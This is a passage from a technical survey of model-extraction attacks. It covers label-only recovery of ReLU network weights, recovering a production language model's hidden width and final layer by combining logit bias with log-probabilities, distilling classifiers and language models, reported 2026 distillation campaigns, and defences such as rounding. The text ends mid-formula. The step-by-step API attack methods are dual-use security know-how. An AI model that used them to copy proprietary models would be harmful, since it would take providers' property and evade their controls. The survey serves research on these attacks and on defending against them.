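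They later demonstrated the whole attack using labels alone, on an artificial network with 32 inputs and three hidden layers of 32 neurons. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* argues that the network's design made the signs unusually easy to find. The weight vectors in each hidden layer were at right angles to one another, and the biases kept each neuron on for about half the inputs. At suitable starting points, moving along the boundary on a neuron's off side then did not affect later layers, so any switch in a later layer showed that the neuron was on.

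### Neurons that are almost always on

Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, dispute the claim that the 2025 attack has polynomial cost. The attack needs at least two intersection points for every neuron, and a neuron that never switches between on and off has none. The attacker can ignore a neuron that is always off, but one that is always on affects every later layer.

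Ito and colleagues trained networks with 20 layers of up to 256 neurons on handwritten digits and on pictures of clothing. They fed in random inputs and recorded how often each neuron was on. The lowest probability of a neuron being on in each layer fell exponentially with depth, and so did the lowest probability of a neuron being off.

They also collected a million intersection points and found that a neuron's share of them was proportional to 2p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the neuron is on. The value of 2p(1 − p) is the chance that two random inputs put the neuron in different states. It is 0.5 for a neuron that is on half the time and 0.000002 for one that is off once in a million inputs, so the attacker would have to collect about 250,000 times as many points to find the second neuron as often as the first.

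Leaving such a neuron out causes errors in the weights recovered for the next layer. Suppose u₁ and u₂ are outputs of an earlier layer that the attacker has already recovered. They can't be negative, so a neuron that computes p = u₁ + 2u₂ + 5 is always on. A neuron in the next layer computes h − 3p + 20, where h is the output of an ordinary neuron. The value of h at which this neuron switches depends on u₁ and u₂, but an attacker who doesn't know about p would expect it to be fixed. In the trained networks, the error in the weights levelled off as Ito and colleagues used more intersection points. It was smaller in wider networks, but an attacker can't choose the target's width.

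Their remedy, cross-layer extraction, recovers the missing neuron from the layer after it. Because p is always on, its ReLU never does anything, and the attacker can substitute its formula:

h − 3(u₁ + 2u₂ + 5) + 20 = h − 3u₁ − 6u₂ + 5.

This is linear in h, u₁ and u₂, so the attacker looks for a flat boundary in all three quantities together. The coefficients −3 and −6 give p's signature, (1, 2). The bias of p has merged with the next neuron's, but this is harmless as long as p stays on. If several neurons in a layer are always on, the attacker recovers only mixtures of their weights, but enough different mixtures produce the same outputs as the original neurons.

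Grouping the points is harder in this version because h also depends on u₁ and u₂, and pairs of points always appear to match. Ito and colleagues found that groups of three points were enough in networks with 128 or 256 neurons per layer, while networks with 64 needed groups of four. In their tests, up to 13 neurons in the fourth layer were always on. The recovered mixtures matched the true weights to within an angle of about 10⁻⁸, but the researchers assumed noise-free intersection points. They describe both their attack and the original as entirely theoretical.

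Whether label-only extraction is polynomial therefore depends on how closely the copy must match the target. If it must match on every input, a neuron that switches off for only one input in a trillion can make the number of queries enormous, as with the decision tree that returns "yes" for a single combination. If it must match only on nearly all inputs from a stated distribution, the attacker can treat that neuron as permanently on. If 100 neurons each switch off for at most one input in a billion, treating them all as permanently on causes errors on at most one input in ten million.

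It is also unclear how often the problem arises in practice. Canales-Martínez and colleagues found no such neurons in their network with eight hidden layers, according to Ito and colleagues, who also found none in the smaller networks they attacked in 2026.

### Signs without further queries

In September 2026, *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction*, by the same three researchers, removed the need to walk along the boundary. Its method uses only the directions that the attacker already measured while finding the signatures. A neuron's weights contribute to the direction of the decision boundary only when it is on, so the boundary's direction tends to resemble the neuron's signature more on the side where the neuron is on.

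The cosine of the angle between two directions measures how much they have in common. It is 0 for directions at right angles and 1 or −1 for parallel ones. In the two-neuron example, the cosines are:

| Neuron | Signature | Cosine where neuron is on | Cosine where neuron is off |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 2) | 0.98 | 0.32 |
| Second | (1, −1) | −0.49 | −0.32 |

In both rows, the cosine further from zero belongs to the side where the neuron is on. For the second neuron, this is the side where x₁ − x₂ is less than 3, so the attacker reverses the signature's sign.

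A single intersection point can give a wrong result because other neurons also affect the boundary's direction. The attacker therefore squares the two cosines at each point, subtracts one square from the other, and averages the differences across points. In deep layers, the attacker must first correct for earlier layers stretching some directions and compressing others, and for weights that cluster in similar directions.

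For a layer with m neurons, the researchers estimate that the corrected cosines have a variance of about 6/m on the on side and 2/m on the off side. The difference between the squares then averages 4/m, with a standard deviation of about √80/m. Over N points, the average is

√N · 4 / √80

standard errors from zero. This exceeds 3 when N is at least 45. The width m cancels out, so wider layers should not need more points per neuron.

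The researchers tested this on a digit recogniser with five hidden layers of 128 neurons. With 50 intersection points per neuron, the method found 506 of 510 signs in the second to fifth layers, and a further check corrected the four mistakes. Walking along the boundary from the same points found 337, not far above the 255 expected from guessing, though that method was designed for many more points. The researchers supplied exact intersection points, signatures and earlier layers, so the test measured only the sign step.

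### Copying whole trained networks

Running the entire attack from labels alone raised other problems, because the attacker has to group noisy points without knowing which layer they come from. Points on a neuron in the next layer can pass the grouping test and look like a neuron in the current one, as can points that lie on the same flat piece of decision boundary. To detect the first kind of false neuron, the attacker calculates where its activation boundary should cross the decision boundary elsewhere and checks for a bend there. To detect the second kind, the attacker checks whether the supposed signature is just the direction of the decision boundary.

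Some signatures were also missing weights. The attacker can't recover the weight between an earlier neuron and the target neuron from intersection points where the earlier neuron is off. The attacker searches for a point where the earlier neuron is on and the target neuron switches, and if there isn't one, recovers the missing weight from the next layer by cross-layer extraction.

With these additions, the researchers copied four trained networks, each with 784 inputs, ten classes and 16 neurons per hidden layer. They describe this as the first extraction of trained deep ReLU networks from labels alone.

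| Training pictures | Hidden layers | Intersection points | Total queries | Hidden neurons recovered | Label agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 4 | 20,000 | 5.3 billion | 64 of 64 | 98.48% |
| Digits | 6 | 400,000 | 106 billion | 93 of 96 | 99.95% |
| Clothing | 4 | 20,000 | 5.3 billion | 64 of 64 | 100.00% |
| Clothing | 6 | 400,000 | 106 billion | 95 of 96 | 99.74% |

The four neurons that the attack missed were active on at most 1% of random inputs. The attack used almost all its queries to collect the intersection points. Recovering the signatures took at most a few tens of millions more, and recovering the signs took none. After collection, the computation took between two minutes and about an hour and a half.

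The researchers measured agreement on 100,000 random inputs, with each pixel drawn independently from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Such inputs look like static and include negative brightness values, so the results don't show how often the copies would agree with their targets on real images of digits or clothes. The results may also overstate how good the copies are, because if a network puts most static in one class, even a poor copy can agree with it often.

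The lowest score is puzzling. The researchers suggest that numerical errors and missing neurons may have caused the disagreements, but the attack recovered every hidden neuron in the four-layer digit network, with hidden weights accurate to about one part in 100,000. That figure doesn't cover the biases or the output layer, so the errors may lie there.

### Faster grouping and convolutional networks

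In August 2026, Chen, Tang and colleagues introduced a test for the grouping step that needs only four directions for each pair of points, the directions of the boundary on either side of each point. The original test compares hundreds for each pair in a wide layer. A neuron's signature is a combination of the two directions measured at any of its intersection points. If two points belong to the same neuron, the two directions at each point can be combined to give the same signature, so all four directions fit into three dimensions. Four unrelated directions would need four dimensions.

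An even faster version estimates the signature from each point separately and compares the estimates. In one experiment, it grouped 2,000 points in about a minute, while the original test would have taken an estimated 847 hours.

They tried the faster methods on a digit recogniser with 64 inputs, four hidden layers of 64 neurons and about 17,000 parameters. Recovering the first layer's signatures took 21 million queries, and the second layer's took 1.8 billion. In the third layer, 4.9 billion queries recovered 26 of the 64 signatures. The copy is only partial, but the layers are wider than those in the September attack. Both attacks suggest that the number of queries needed to reach every neuron in deep layers is a more serious obstacle than computing time.

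Convolutional networks are easier to extract in one respect, because they apply the same small set of weights, called a kernel, at every position in an image. Chen, Tang and colleagues therefore group intersection points by kernel instead of by neuron, which puts more points in each group. They used 2.1 billion label queries to recover the two convolutional layers (roughly 2,600 parameters) of LeNet-5, a small image classifier from the 1990s. They did not recover the fully connected layers that follow.

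An earlier attack on the same layers used numeric outputs and needed 164 million queries, about one-thirteenth as many as the label-only attack. The ratio between labels and scores was similar, at 14, for the linear classifier with 64 inputs. The explanation may be similar too, since a halving search again has to find one digit after another. But the two attacks on LeNet-5 also used different methods, and the label-only attack recovered the parameters more accurately, with a largest error several hundred times smaller.

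### Labels compared with numbers

For fully connected networks, the targets do not match as closely. The following table lists the label-only attacks alongside exact extraction from numeric outputs and the 2016 retraining attack.

| Attack | Output used | Hidden neurons | Parameters | Queries | Queries per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov | Number | 40 in three layers | 1,110 | 228,000 | 210 |
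| Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov | Number | 60 in two layers | 4,020 | 371,000 | 92 |
| Chen, Dong and colleagues | Label | 2 in one layer | 1,573 | 1.3 million | 830 |
| *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* | Label | 64 in four layers | 13,546 | 5.3 billion | 390,000 |
| *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* | Label | 96 in six layers | 14,090 | 106 billion | 7.5 million |
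| Tramèr and colleagues (retraining) | Label | 20 in one layer | 1,082 (average) | 108,200 | 100 |

These attacks show that an attacker who sees only labels can solve for a deep network's weights instead of learning statistically from examples. The attacker uses the labels to find points on the decision boundary by binary search. Each point gives an equation, as it does for a linear classifier, and enough equations determine the weights.

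However, statistical learning at 100 queries per parameter would take only about 1.4 million queries to retrain a copy of the four-layer digit network, nearly 4,000 times fewer than exact extraction used. The 2016 copies agreed with their targets on 98.24% of uniform inputs, slightly below exact extraction's weakest result of 98.48%. The comparison is loose because the 2016 targets had only one hidden layer and the random inputs followed a different distribution. Still, an attacker who only wants matching labels has little reason to extract exact weights.

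The low information content of labels explains only a small part of the number of queries. Fixing 13,546 parameters to one part in 100,000 takes about 230,000 bits, but the attack used 5.3 billion labels. Each halving search is efficient, but the attack runs far too many of them. It measures 784 inputs on both sides of each of 20,000 intersection points, for a total of about 31 million measurements, or more than 2,000 per parameter. A method that aimed its searches at neurons it had not yet found might need far fewer. The researchers name the collection of intersection points as the step to improve.

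The number of queries rose sharply with depth. The researchers used 20 times as many queries on the six-layer networks as on the four-layer ones, although the six-layer networks have only 4% more parameters. Two depths are too few to show whether the number grows exponentially, and the researchers may have collected more points than they needed.

At Amazon's 2016 price, the four-layer attack would have cost about $530,000 and the six-layer attack about $10.6 million, for networks that anyone could train on public data in minutes. Like exact extraction from numeric outputs, the attacks also require a known layout, arbitrary inputs and high-precision arithmetic.

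## Large classifiers and language models

The label-only attack on the six-layer digit network used 106 billion queries to recover about 14,000 parameters. Commercial image classifiers can have hundreds of millions of parameters, and language models have billions. At that size, attackers have had to limit themselves to solving equations for a single layer of a language model, or to training copies on a large model's answers without recovering any of its parameters.

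A language model processes text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To predict the next token, it computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) gives five reasons why the attacks on ReLU networks don't carry over to such models. Precision is limited, text can't change in tiny steps, and the models use other kinds of neuron. They also contain components that the attacks can't handle, such as attention, which combines information from different parts of the text, and they are orders of magnitude larger than any network extracted before.

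### Solving for the last layer

However complicated the earlier layers are, the last step is simple. By then the model has reduced the text to a list of h numbers, called the hidden state. It multiplies this list by a matrix W to get the logits:

z = W g.

Here g is the hidden state and z is the list of v logits, one for each token in the vocabulary. The model's hidden width, h, is much smaller than v. The smallest LLaMA model, for example, has a hidden width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. The last layer is therefore a softmax regression with thousands of classes, but the attacker can't see its inputs.

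Suppose a model has four tokens and a hidden width of 2, and computes the logits g₁, g₂, g₁ + g₂ and 2g₁ − g₂. Three prompts might give these answers:

| Prompt | Hidden state (secret) | Token A | Token B | Token C | Token D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 2) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Second | (3, 1) | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Third | (2, −1) | 2 | −1 | 1 | 5 |

The third answer is the second minus the first. Every later answer will also be a combination of the first two, so an attacker who sees only the logits can work out that the hidden width is 2.

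The same argument holds at any size. If the attacker writes n answers as the columns of a matrix Q, and H is the matrix of the unknown hidden states, then

Q = W H.

Since W has only h columns, Q has at most h linearly independent columns. The number of independent columns reaches h after about h different prompts, unless the hidden states span fewer dimensions. Slightly more than h answers therefore reveal the hidden width.

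Real answers contain rounding errors, so none is exactly a combination of the others. Attackers therefore use the singular value decomposition, which finds the perpendicular directions in which the answers vary and measures the variation in each. The first h measurements are large and the rest are close to zero, so the attacker finds the width, h, by looking for the sharpest drop. Carlini and colleagues tested this on six open models, and for five of them their estimate of the width was off by at most one. For GPT-2 Small they got 757 instead of 768, because the model effectively uses only 757 dimensions.

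The answers also reveal the layer itself, up to an unknown h × h matrix G. In the example, the first two answers, written as columns, equal W multiplied by the matrix of the two secret hidden states. In general, the attacker obtains W G. No query can reveal G, because multiplying W by G and every hidden state by the inverse of G leaves the logits unchanged. This ambiguity is a larger version of the harmless rescaling in ReLU networks. With 100,000 tokens and a hidden width of 4,096, W has 410 million entries and G has 17 million, so the ambiguity accounts for about 4% of the layer's degrees of freedom.

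To check their copies, Carlini and colleagues chose the G that brought each copy closest to the true layer. The typical error in a weight was then between 0.00003 and 0.0006, compared with 0.02 for random weights. However, the layer is a small part of the model, with about 131 million of the roughly 7 billion parameters (2%) in the smallest LLaMA.

An attacker can in principle narrow down G. Nearly all current language models rescale the hidden state to a fixed length right before the last layer, which puts every hidden state on a sphere. W maps this sphere to an ellipsoid, whose shape shows how much W stretches each direction. Only a rotation then remains unknown. Khilar (2026) points out in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* that this rotation can never be recovered from the logits, because rotating the hidden states and W in opposite directions leaves the output unchanged.

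Fitting the ellipsoid takes about h²/2 answers, because it has about h²/2 coefficients, whereas finding the width takes about h. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, fitted the ellipsoid of a model with a million parameters and a hidden width of 64. They estimated that doing the same for OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo would take 10.8 million full answers and cost over $150,000. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the queries would cost over $16 million at gpt-4-turbo's prices, and the computation would take thousands of years. They extrapolated the computation time from widths of 256 and below, and warn that it is only a rough guide. They propose using the ellipsoid as a signature, because a third party who knows it can check whether a given list of probabilities came from the model.

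### From five probabilities to all the logits

Carlini and colleagues knew of no commercial interface that returned a full list of logits, but two features of OpenAI's interface were together enough to recover one. The interface returned log-probabilities, the natural logarithms of the probabilities, for the five most likely tokens. It also let customers add a logit bias, a number between −100 and 100, to the logits of up to 300 tokens, for example to stop the model from using a particular word.

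Suppose the attacker adds a bias B to token i and leaves the likeliest token, R, alone. The interface returns

yᵢ = zᵢ + B − S and y_R = z_R − S,

where S depends on all the logits at once. The attacker doesn't know S, but subtracting one equation from the other removes it:

zᵢ − z_R = yᵢ − y_R − B.

The three-class model from the start of the report has logits 2, 1 and −1. If its interface returns only the top two log-probabilities, the third class is normally hidden. Adding a bias of 10 to the third logit raises it to 9, and the interface then returns −0.0012 for the third class and −7.0012 for the first. The third class's value is 7 higher than the first's, and subtracting the bias gives −3, the original third logit minus the first.

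If each query returns five log-probabilities and one serves as the reference, the attacker learns four new logits per query. Recovering all the logits for one prompt from a model with a 100,000-token vocabulary therefore takes 25,000 queries. Finding only the width h takes fewer queries, because the attacker needs the logits of only slightly more than h tokens.

With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues attacked five of its models that were available in January 2024:

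| Model | Hidden width | Queries for the width | Cost | Queries for the layer | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | under 2 million | $1 | under 20 million | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | under 4 million | $2 | under 40 million | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | under 4 million | $2 | not attempted | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | under 40 million | $200 | under 400 million (estimate) | $2,000 (estimate) |
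| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | under 40 million | $800 | under 400 million (estimate) | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed all five widths and asked the researchers not to publish the last two. The typical errors in the recovered weights were 0.0005 for ada and 0.0007 for babbage. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, ada's last layer has about 51 million weights, so the attack took fewer than 0.4 queries per parameter, compared with at least 12 for the attacks on ReLU networks. The difference is not surprising, since each query here returned four useful numbers and the equations were linear from the start.

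Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) independently discovered the same weakness in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. In February 2024 they collected nearly 6,000 full answers from gpt-3.5-turbo and found the drop between 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the true width was 4,096, since designers usually choose powers of two and faulty answers can only make the width look larger. From this they guessed that the model had about 7 billion active parameters. Both guesses are much less certain than the upper limit of 4,650.

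They also found that an attacker who has collected h full answers can use the recovered space to calculate all the logits of any later answer from only h of them. In the four-token example, the logits of A and B determine those of C and D. For a model with a hidden width of 4,096, this reduces the number of queries needed for each further answer from 25,000 to about 1,000, which helps anyone who wants full logits for training a copy.

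The attack also works when the interface returns only the chosen token, without probabilities. The attacker can raise another token's bias until the model chooses that token instead. The bias at the switch equals the gap between the two logits, so this is again a binary search for a decision boundary. Searching for one token at a time, Carlini and colleagues needed ten queries per logit for about 7 bits of precision. Their best method biases many tokens at once, so each answer picks out one of several candidates and provides more than one bit of information. It took 3.7 queries per logit and gave 18 bits of precision, compared with 0.25 queries and 23 bits when the interface returned five log-probabilities. The attack without probabilities therefore took about 15 times as many queries per logit, close to the factors of 14 for linear classifiers and 13 for the convolutional layers of LeNet-5.

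Finlayson and colleagues underestimate how many calls a halving search needs in this situation. They estimate that one full answer takes 800,000 calls, or eight per token, for a search that narrows a range of 100 to one millionth. Eight is the number of decimal digits, but halving takes 27 steps per token, or 2.7 million calls in total.

### What providers changed

Carlini and colleagues notified the affected companies in December 2023. Their web post *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) reports that Google changed its interface after the usual 90 days and OpenAI followed on March 3, 2024. Both companies limited the use of logit bias and log-probabilities in the same query, which made the attack considerably more expensive but not impossible. Anthropic had never offered logit bias, so its models were not vulnerable.

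A customer described the effect in a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Logit_bias does not work now*. After March 3, a bias still influenced which token the model chose, but the log-probabilities no longer reflected it, so biasing a token no longer revealed its score.

Access to log-probabilities has since become rarer. In October 2025, Finlayson and colleagues described OpenAI as the only major commercial provider that still offered them, and only for a few models. Zhang, Rando and colleagues used log-probabilities from Google's Gemini 2.0 in an attack described in *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, so that model must have returned them at some point. In a 2026 forum thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a customer quoted the error message for OpenAI's newer GPT-5 series that reasoning models don't support log-probabilities.

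In July 2026, OpenAI still documented logit bias for supported models, with the same range of −100 to 100. The search that uses only the chosen token may therefore still work on these models, if they reliably choose the token with the highest logit. Finding a hidden width of 4,096 would take about 17 million logits, or roughly 62 million queries at 3.7 queries per logit.

Zhang and colleagues show that 20 log-probabilities from one query are enough to tell whether a model's logits are in a 32-bit, 16-bit or 8-bit format. Converting logits to log-probabilities shifts them all by the same amount, so an attacker can try different shifts until all 20 values are numbers that a particular format can represent. Using this method, they found that OpenAI had moved from 32-bit logits in GPT-4 to a 16-bit format in GPT-4o. The format is useful to know, but it is far from enough to copy a model.

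### Below the last layer

After recovering the last layer, an attacker can use each answer to compute the hidden state that produced it. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) proves that the log-ratios of any h suitable tokens to a reference token are a linear transformation of the hidden state. The attacker might then try to treat the hidden state as the output of a smaller model and attack the next layer, as with ReLU networks.

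An attacker could collect enough equations to cover every parameter of a large language model. A model with 7 billion parameters and a hidden width of 4,096 would supply one equation per parameter after 1.7 million full answers. But the last layer is easy to recover only because it is linear, and Carlini and colleagues explain in their post that the argument fails if there is a single nonlinear step between two layers. Attackers got past such steps in ReLU networks by varying the inputs smoothly and looking for bends in the output, but tokens are discrete and can't be varied this way.

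Another explanation, from Khilar, is that most of the parameters below the last layer cannot be recovered from the output. In a small artificial model, the inputs to a layer varied in only 8 of 64 directions. Changing the layer's weights for the other 56 directions had no effect on any output, so 1,792 of the 2,048 weights in one matrix could not be determined. Adding two neurons that cancel each other out would also leave the output unchanged, so even the layer's size was uncertain.

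This rules out recovering the original weights, but it matters less for copying the model, because weights that never affect an output don't need to be right in the copy. Khilar's model had very low-dimensional inputs by design, and the share of undetectable weights in a real language model could be quite different.

In *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) look for equations that describe the whole model without reference to its layers. The equations relate the rows of a table that has a row for every possible beginning of a text and a column for every pair of a continuation and a next token. Each cell holds the logit of that token after that beginning and continuation. If the table has rank d, the attacker can write the row for any new beginning as a linear combination of the rows for d known beginnings, and so predict how the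 model would continue the new one.

Golowich and colleagues prove that a polynomial-time attacker with logit queries can learn any model close enough to this form. Samples of the model's text would not be enough in general, because even with d = 2 such a model can encode a parity function with random errors, and researchers believe no efficient method can learn noisy parities from random samples.

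Real models only partly satisfy the condition. The proof needs the error of the best rank-d table to fall as a high power of 1/d. In a language model with a billion parameters, Golowich and colleagues found that the error fell as about 1/d^0.1, so halving it requires a rank about 1,000 times higher. They tried a simplified version of the method on a model with 8 million parameters that writes children's stories. With a rank of 4,000, the copy produced sentences such as "He was very upset, but he still soundly looked down the newspaper". The method evidently captures some grammar, but the copy is far from accurate even for a model this small.

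### Training a copy of an image classifier

A retraining attack avoids these problems because the attacker doesn't need to know what happens inside the target. Training one model on another's answers, also called distillation, is a standard way to transfer behaviour between models. In a table of earlier attacks, Jagielski and colleagues list Knockoff Nets, which trained on the target's probabilities, and Copycat CNN, which needed only labels.

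Their own largest target was the image classifier with 193 million parameters mentioned at the start of the report. Its developers had trained it on a billion Instagram pictures. The attackers used pictures from ImageNet, a public collection with 1,000 classes, and compared three sources of answers for the same pictures. The results below are for the larger of two copies. They count an answer as right if the copy's top five classes include the correct class or, when measuring agreement, the target's class.

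| Pictures used | Source of answers | Accuracy | Agreement with target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130,000 | ImageNet's own labels, no queries | 83.50% | 84.96% |
| 130,000 | Target's top 5 probabilities | 85.00% | 86.67% |
| 130,000 | All 1,000 of the target's probabilities | 84.81% | 86.36% |
| 1.3 million | ImageNet's own labels, no queries | 93.70% | 95.11% |
| 1.3 million | Target's top 5 probabilities | 94.21% | 95.85% |
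| 1.3 million | All 1,000 of the target's probabilities | 94.26% | 96.24% |

Hiding 995 of the 1,000 probabilities changed the copy's agreement with the original model by less than half a point. An equation solver would have lost nearly all its equations, but a copy learns mainly from the probabilities of the few classes that resemble the picture. Using ten times as many pictures raised agreement by about ten points.

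In the rows without queries, a network that never saw the target's answers still agreed with it 95.11% of the time, because both were usually right. The 1.3 million queries raised agreement by about one percentage point. High agreement on test pictures is therefore weak evidence of copying unless it is compared with the agreement of an independently trained model.

The labels in the table came from people, so it doesn't show how much a label-only interface would have hindered the attacker. Such an interface would have returned the labels the target model predicted, including the wrong ones.

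Jagielski and colleagues then asked how few queries an attacker could use with a large supply of unlabelled pictures. They used MixMatch, a method that guesses labels for the unlabelled pictures and trains on the guesses as well as on the target's answers. Each target distinguished ten classes, house-number digits in one case and everyday objects and animals in the other:

| Target | Method | Agreement, 250 queries | Agreement, 4,000 queries |
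|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | Queried pictures only | 79.48% | 94.71% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | MixMatch | 96.38% | 97.61% |
| Objects and animals (CIFAR-10) | Queried pictures only | 53.61% | 87.37% |
| Objects and animals (CIFAR-10) | MixMatch | 88.79% | 93.99% |

In both cases, 250 queries with the attacker's extra pictures gave a better copy than 4,000 queries without them. The test favoured the attacker, because the extra pictures were the target's training pictures with the labels removed. An attacker would rarely have these, and pictures from another source would presumably help less.

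The copy's quality therefore depends on how much the attacker already knows about pictures, which the multiplier α doesn't measure. Zhao and colleagues consider current theory insufficient to determine the limits of extraction under different constraints.

Attackers at the other extreme have no pictures at all. In *data-free* attacks, a second network generates inputs, typically ones on which the copy and the target disagree, and the attacker queries the target with them. Such attacks need millions of queries. *Data-Free Model Extraction* (2020) shows that the format of the scores can matter as well as their content. Copies trained on log-probabilities never exceeded 75% accuracy, although log-probabilities differ from logits only by a constant for each input. Subtracting the average from each list of log-probabilities added no information, but it brought them close to the true logits, which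 averaged nearly zero, and made successful training possible.

### What a language model's answers teach

Distilling a language model works the same way, with prompts in place of pictures. The attacker can train on the target's next-token probabilities or on the text it generates. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared the two on a small scale in *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access*.

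Their target was a version of Qwen3, an open model from Alibaba, with 600 million parameters. They had trained it further on school mathematics problems, which raised its score on a test from 4.0% to 44.6%. The attacker started from the same open model without the extra training. Nie and colleagues measured how much of the 40.6-point improvement the attacker recovered:

| What the attacker trained on | Test score | Share of improvement recovered |
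|---|---|---|
| General text, no access to the target | 7.4% | 8% |
| Target's top scores on mathematics questions | 8.8% | 12% |
| Target's full logits on mathematics questions | 26.9% | 56% |
| 2,000 solutions written by the target | 43.0% | 96% |

The top scores were hardly better than no access. With full logits the attacker recovered over half the improvement, and with plain text nearly all of it. This does not necessarily contradict the rest of the report, where numerical scores are more useful to an attacker than labels, because the experiment compares different parts of the target's behaviour as well as different formats. The attacker obtained scores only for the words of the questions, while the written solutions contained the reasoning steps. Nie and colleagues point out that an attacker who queried the scores token by token along a solution would effectively have the solution too.

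The gap was also smaller when the target had learned to write short computer programs. Top scores and full logits each recovered about 45% of its improvement, and written programs recovered all of it.

The attacker used 2,000 solutions for a model with 600 million parameters, or one for every 300,000 parameters. So few were enough because the starting model already had the same architecture and nearly all the same knowledge. Nie and colleagues also tried a target almost three times as large as the copy, but measured only how closely the probabilities matched. In that test, training on the top scores was no better than training without the target. It remains unknown how many answers it would take to transfer a skill between unrelated models.

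Their results also distinguish a copy's agreement with the target from its capability more clearly than the image experiments do. Full logits on general text closed 97% of the gap between the copy's and the target's probabilities on such text, but recovered only 15% of the improvement in mathematics. One method using top scores left the copy's probabilities further from the target's than with no access at all, but still recovered 28% of that improvement.

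The top scores don't fully determine the target's output. Nie and colleagues found that the 20 most likely tokens had a combined probability of 82.4% on average. The other 17.6% could belong to almost any of the remaining 152,000 tokens, so two models could return the same 20 probabilities and still be 0.176 apart in total variation distance. This limit applies to a single answer, and an attacker who exploits the low-dimensional structure of the logits across many answers might do better.

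### The distillation campaigns of 2026

Companies that sell access to language models now accuse competitors of distilling their models on a large scale. Reuters and CNBC reported in June 2026 that Anthropic had attributed 28.8 million queries to operators affiliated with Alibaba. On September 8, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory on distillation by AI companies based in China. OpenAI published *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* on September 30.

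The agencies allege that since at least late 2024, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have extracted billions of tokens, in millions of exchanges, from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique in general, but call it the core of these companies' development strategy and say it has shortened development times and reduced costs.

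The agencies list Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. This is hard to reconcile with the models' release dates. DeepSeek released the first version of R1 in January 2025, and both American models came out in the second half of that year. The agencies may mean later versions of DeepSeek's models, but the period they give would still be wrong.

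The figures show that distillation is practical at a scale far beyond any experiment in this report. They are weak evidence of how many queries it needs, because they record what the operators allegedly used, and a smaller number might have been enough. Some exchanges may not have produced training data, since the agencies also accuse MiniMax of using Claude for its own programming work. To measure efficiency, researchers would need to know how good each company's model would have been without the answers, as Nie and colleagues did in their experiment.

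The campaigns also have a different aim, since a company building a rival product needs a capable model rather than one that agrees with the target. The agencies give no rates of agreement between the models, so the campaigns' results can't be compared with the 99% agreement of 2016.

Queries also differ in how much information they return. Billions of tokens across millions of exchanges is very roughly a thousand tokens per exchange. Even at one bit per token, an answer of that length would carry about 1,000 bits, while a label from a classifier with 1,000 classes carries at most ten. By contrast, recovering the last layer of gpt-3.5-turbo would have taken up to 400 million short queries, about 14 times as many as Anthropic attributed to the Alibaba-affiliated operators, and would have given the attacker none of the model's skills.

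## What limiting the output or the number of queries achieves

Google and OpenAI made the attack on a language model's last layer more expensive by restricting the use of logit bias together with log-probabilities. More generally, providers can round the scores, return some wrong answers, train the model so that its parameters are harder to recover, or charge for queries and watch for suspicious ones. Most of these measures also make the service worse or more expensive for honest customers.

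### Rounding the scores

An attacker who sees rounded scores can set up the same equations, but each one is slightly wrong. Take the two-input logistic regression from earlier, with weights 2 and −1 and bias 0.5. Rounded to two decimal places, its three scores are 0.62, 0.92 and 0.38. Solving the equations gives weights of 1.95 and −0.98 and a bias of 0.49. If both inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1, this copy gives the wrong label only about 0.04% of the time. With one decimal place, the weights are 1.79 and −0.81, the bias is 0.41, and the copy is wrong about 1.5% of the time. This example favors the attacker because the errors in the bias and the second weight cancel out at the boundary. But rounding errors vary from query to query, so an attacker can reduce their effect by collecting more equations than there are unknowns.

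Tramèr and colleagues found that rounding scores to four or five decimal places had no effect on the extraction of softmax regressions. Rounding to two or three places weakened the attack, but the attack still did far better than retraining on labels alone. A score with two decimal places can take 101 values and so carry up to 6.7 bits, compared with one bit for a two-class label. Few customers would miss the third decimal place, but removing it gives little protection against extraction.

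Rounding works better for decision trees, because path-finding uses the scores to tell leaves apart. If 5 of the 6 training examples in one leaf were positive, and 59 of the 71 in another, the leaves score 0.83333 and 0.83099. Rounding to two decimal places gives both leaves a score of 0.83, so the attacker can no longer distinguish them. Even rounding to three or four decimal places protected several classification trees. An attacker could still use the label-only attack on trees, which took about 13 times as many queries as path-finding on the two larger data sets.

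Rounding confidence scores did not protect regression trees, which predict quantities such as medical charges, because an attacker can identify each leaf by its prediction. A provider could round the predictions too, but they are what customers pay for, and every customer would get a less accurate answer.

### Rounding and exact extraction

The attacks that recover a ReLU network's weights from numeric outputs look much easier to stop, because they depend on output changes of around 10⁻¹¹. Noman, Vukelic and Jasuja, in *Output Rounding Is Not a Free Defense Against Cryptanalytic Neural Network Extraction*, a 2026 course report from MIT, tested this on small networks. They rounded each output to the nearest multiple of

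s = 2^(1−N),

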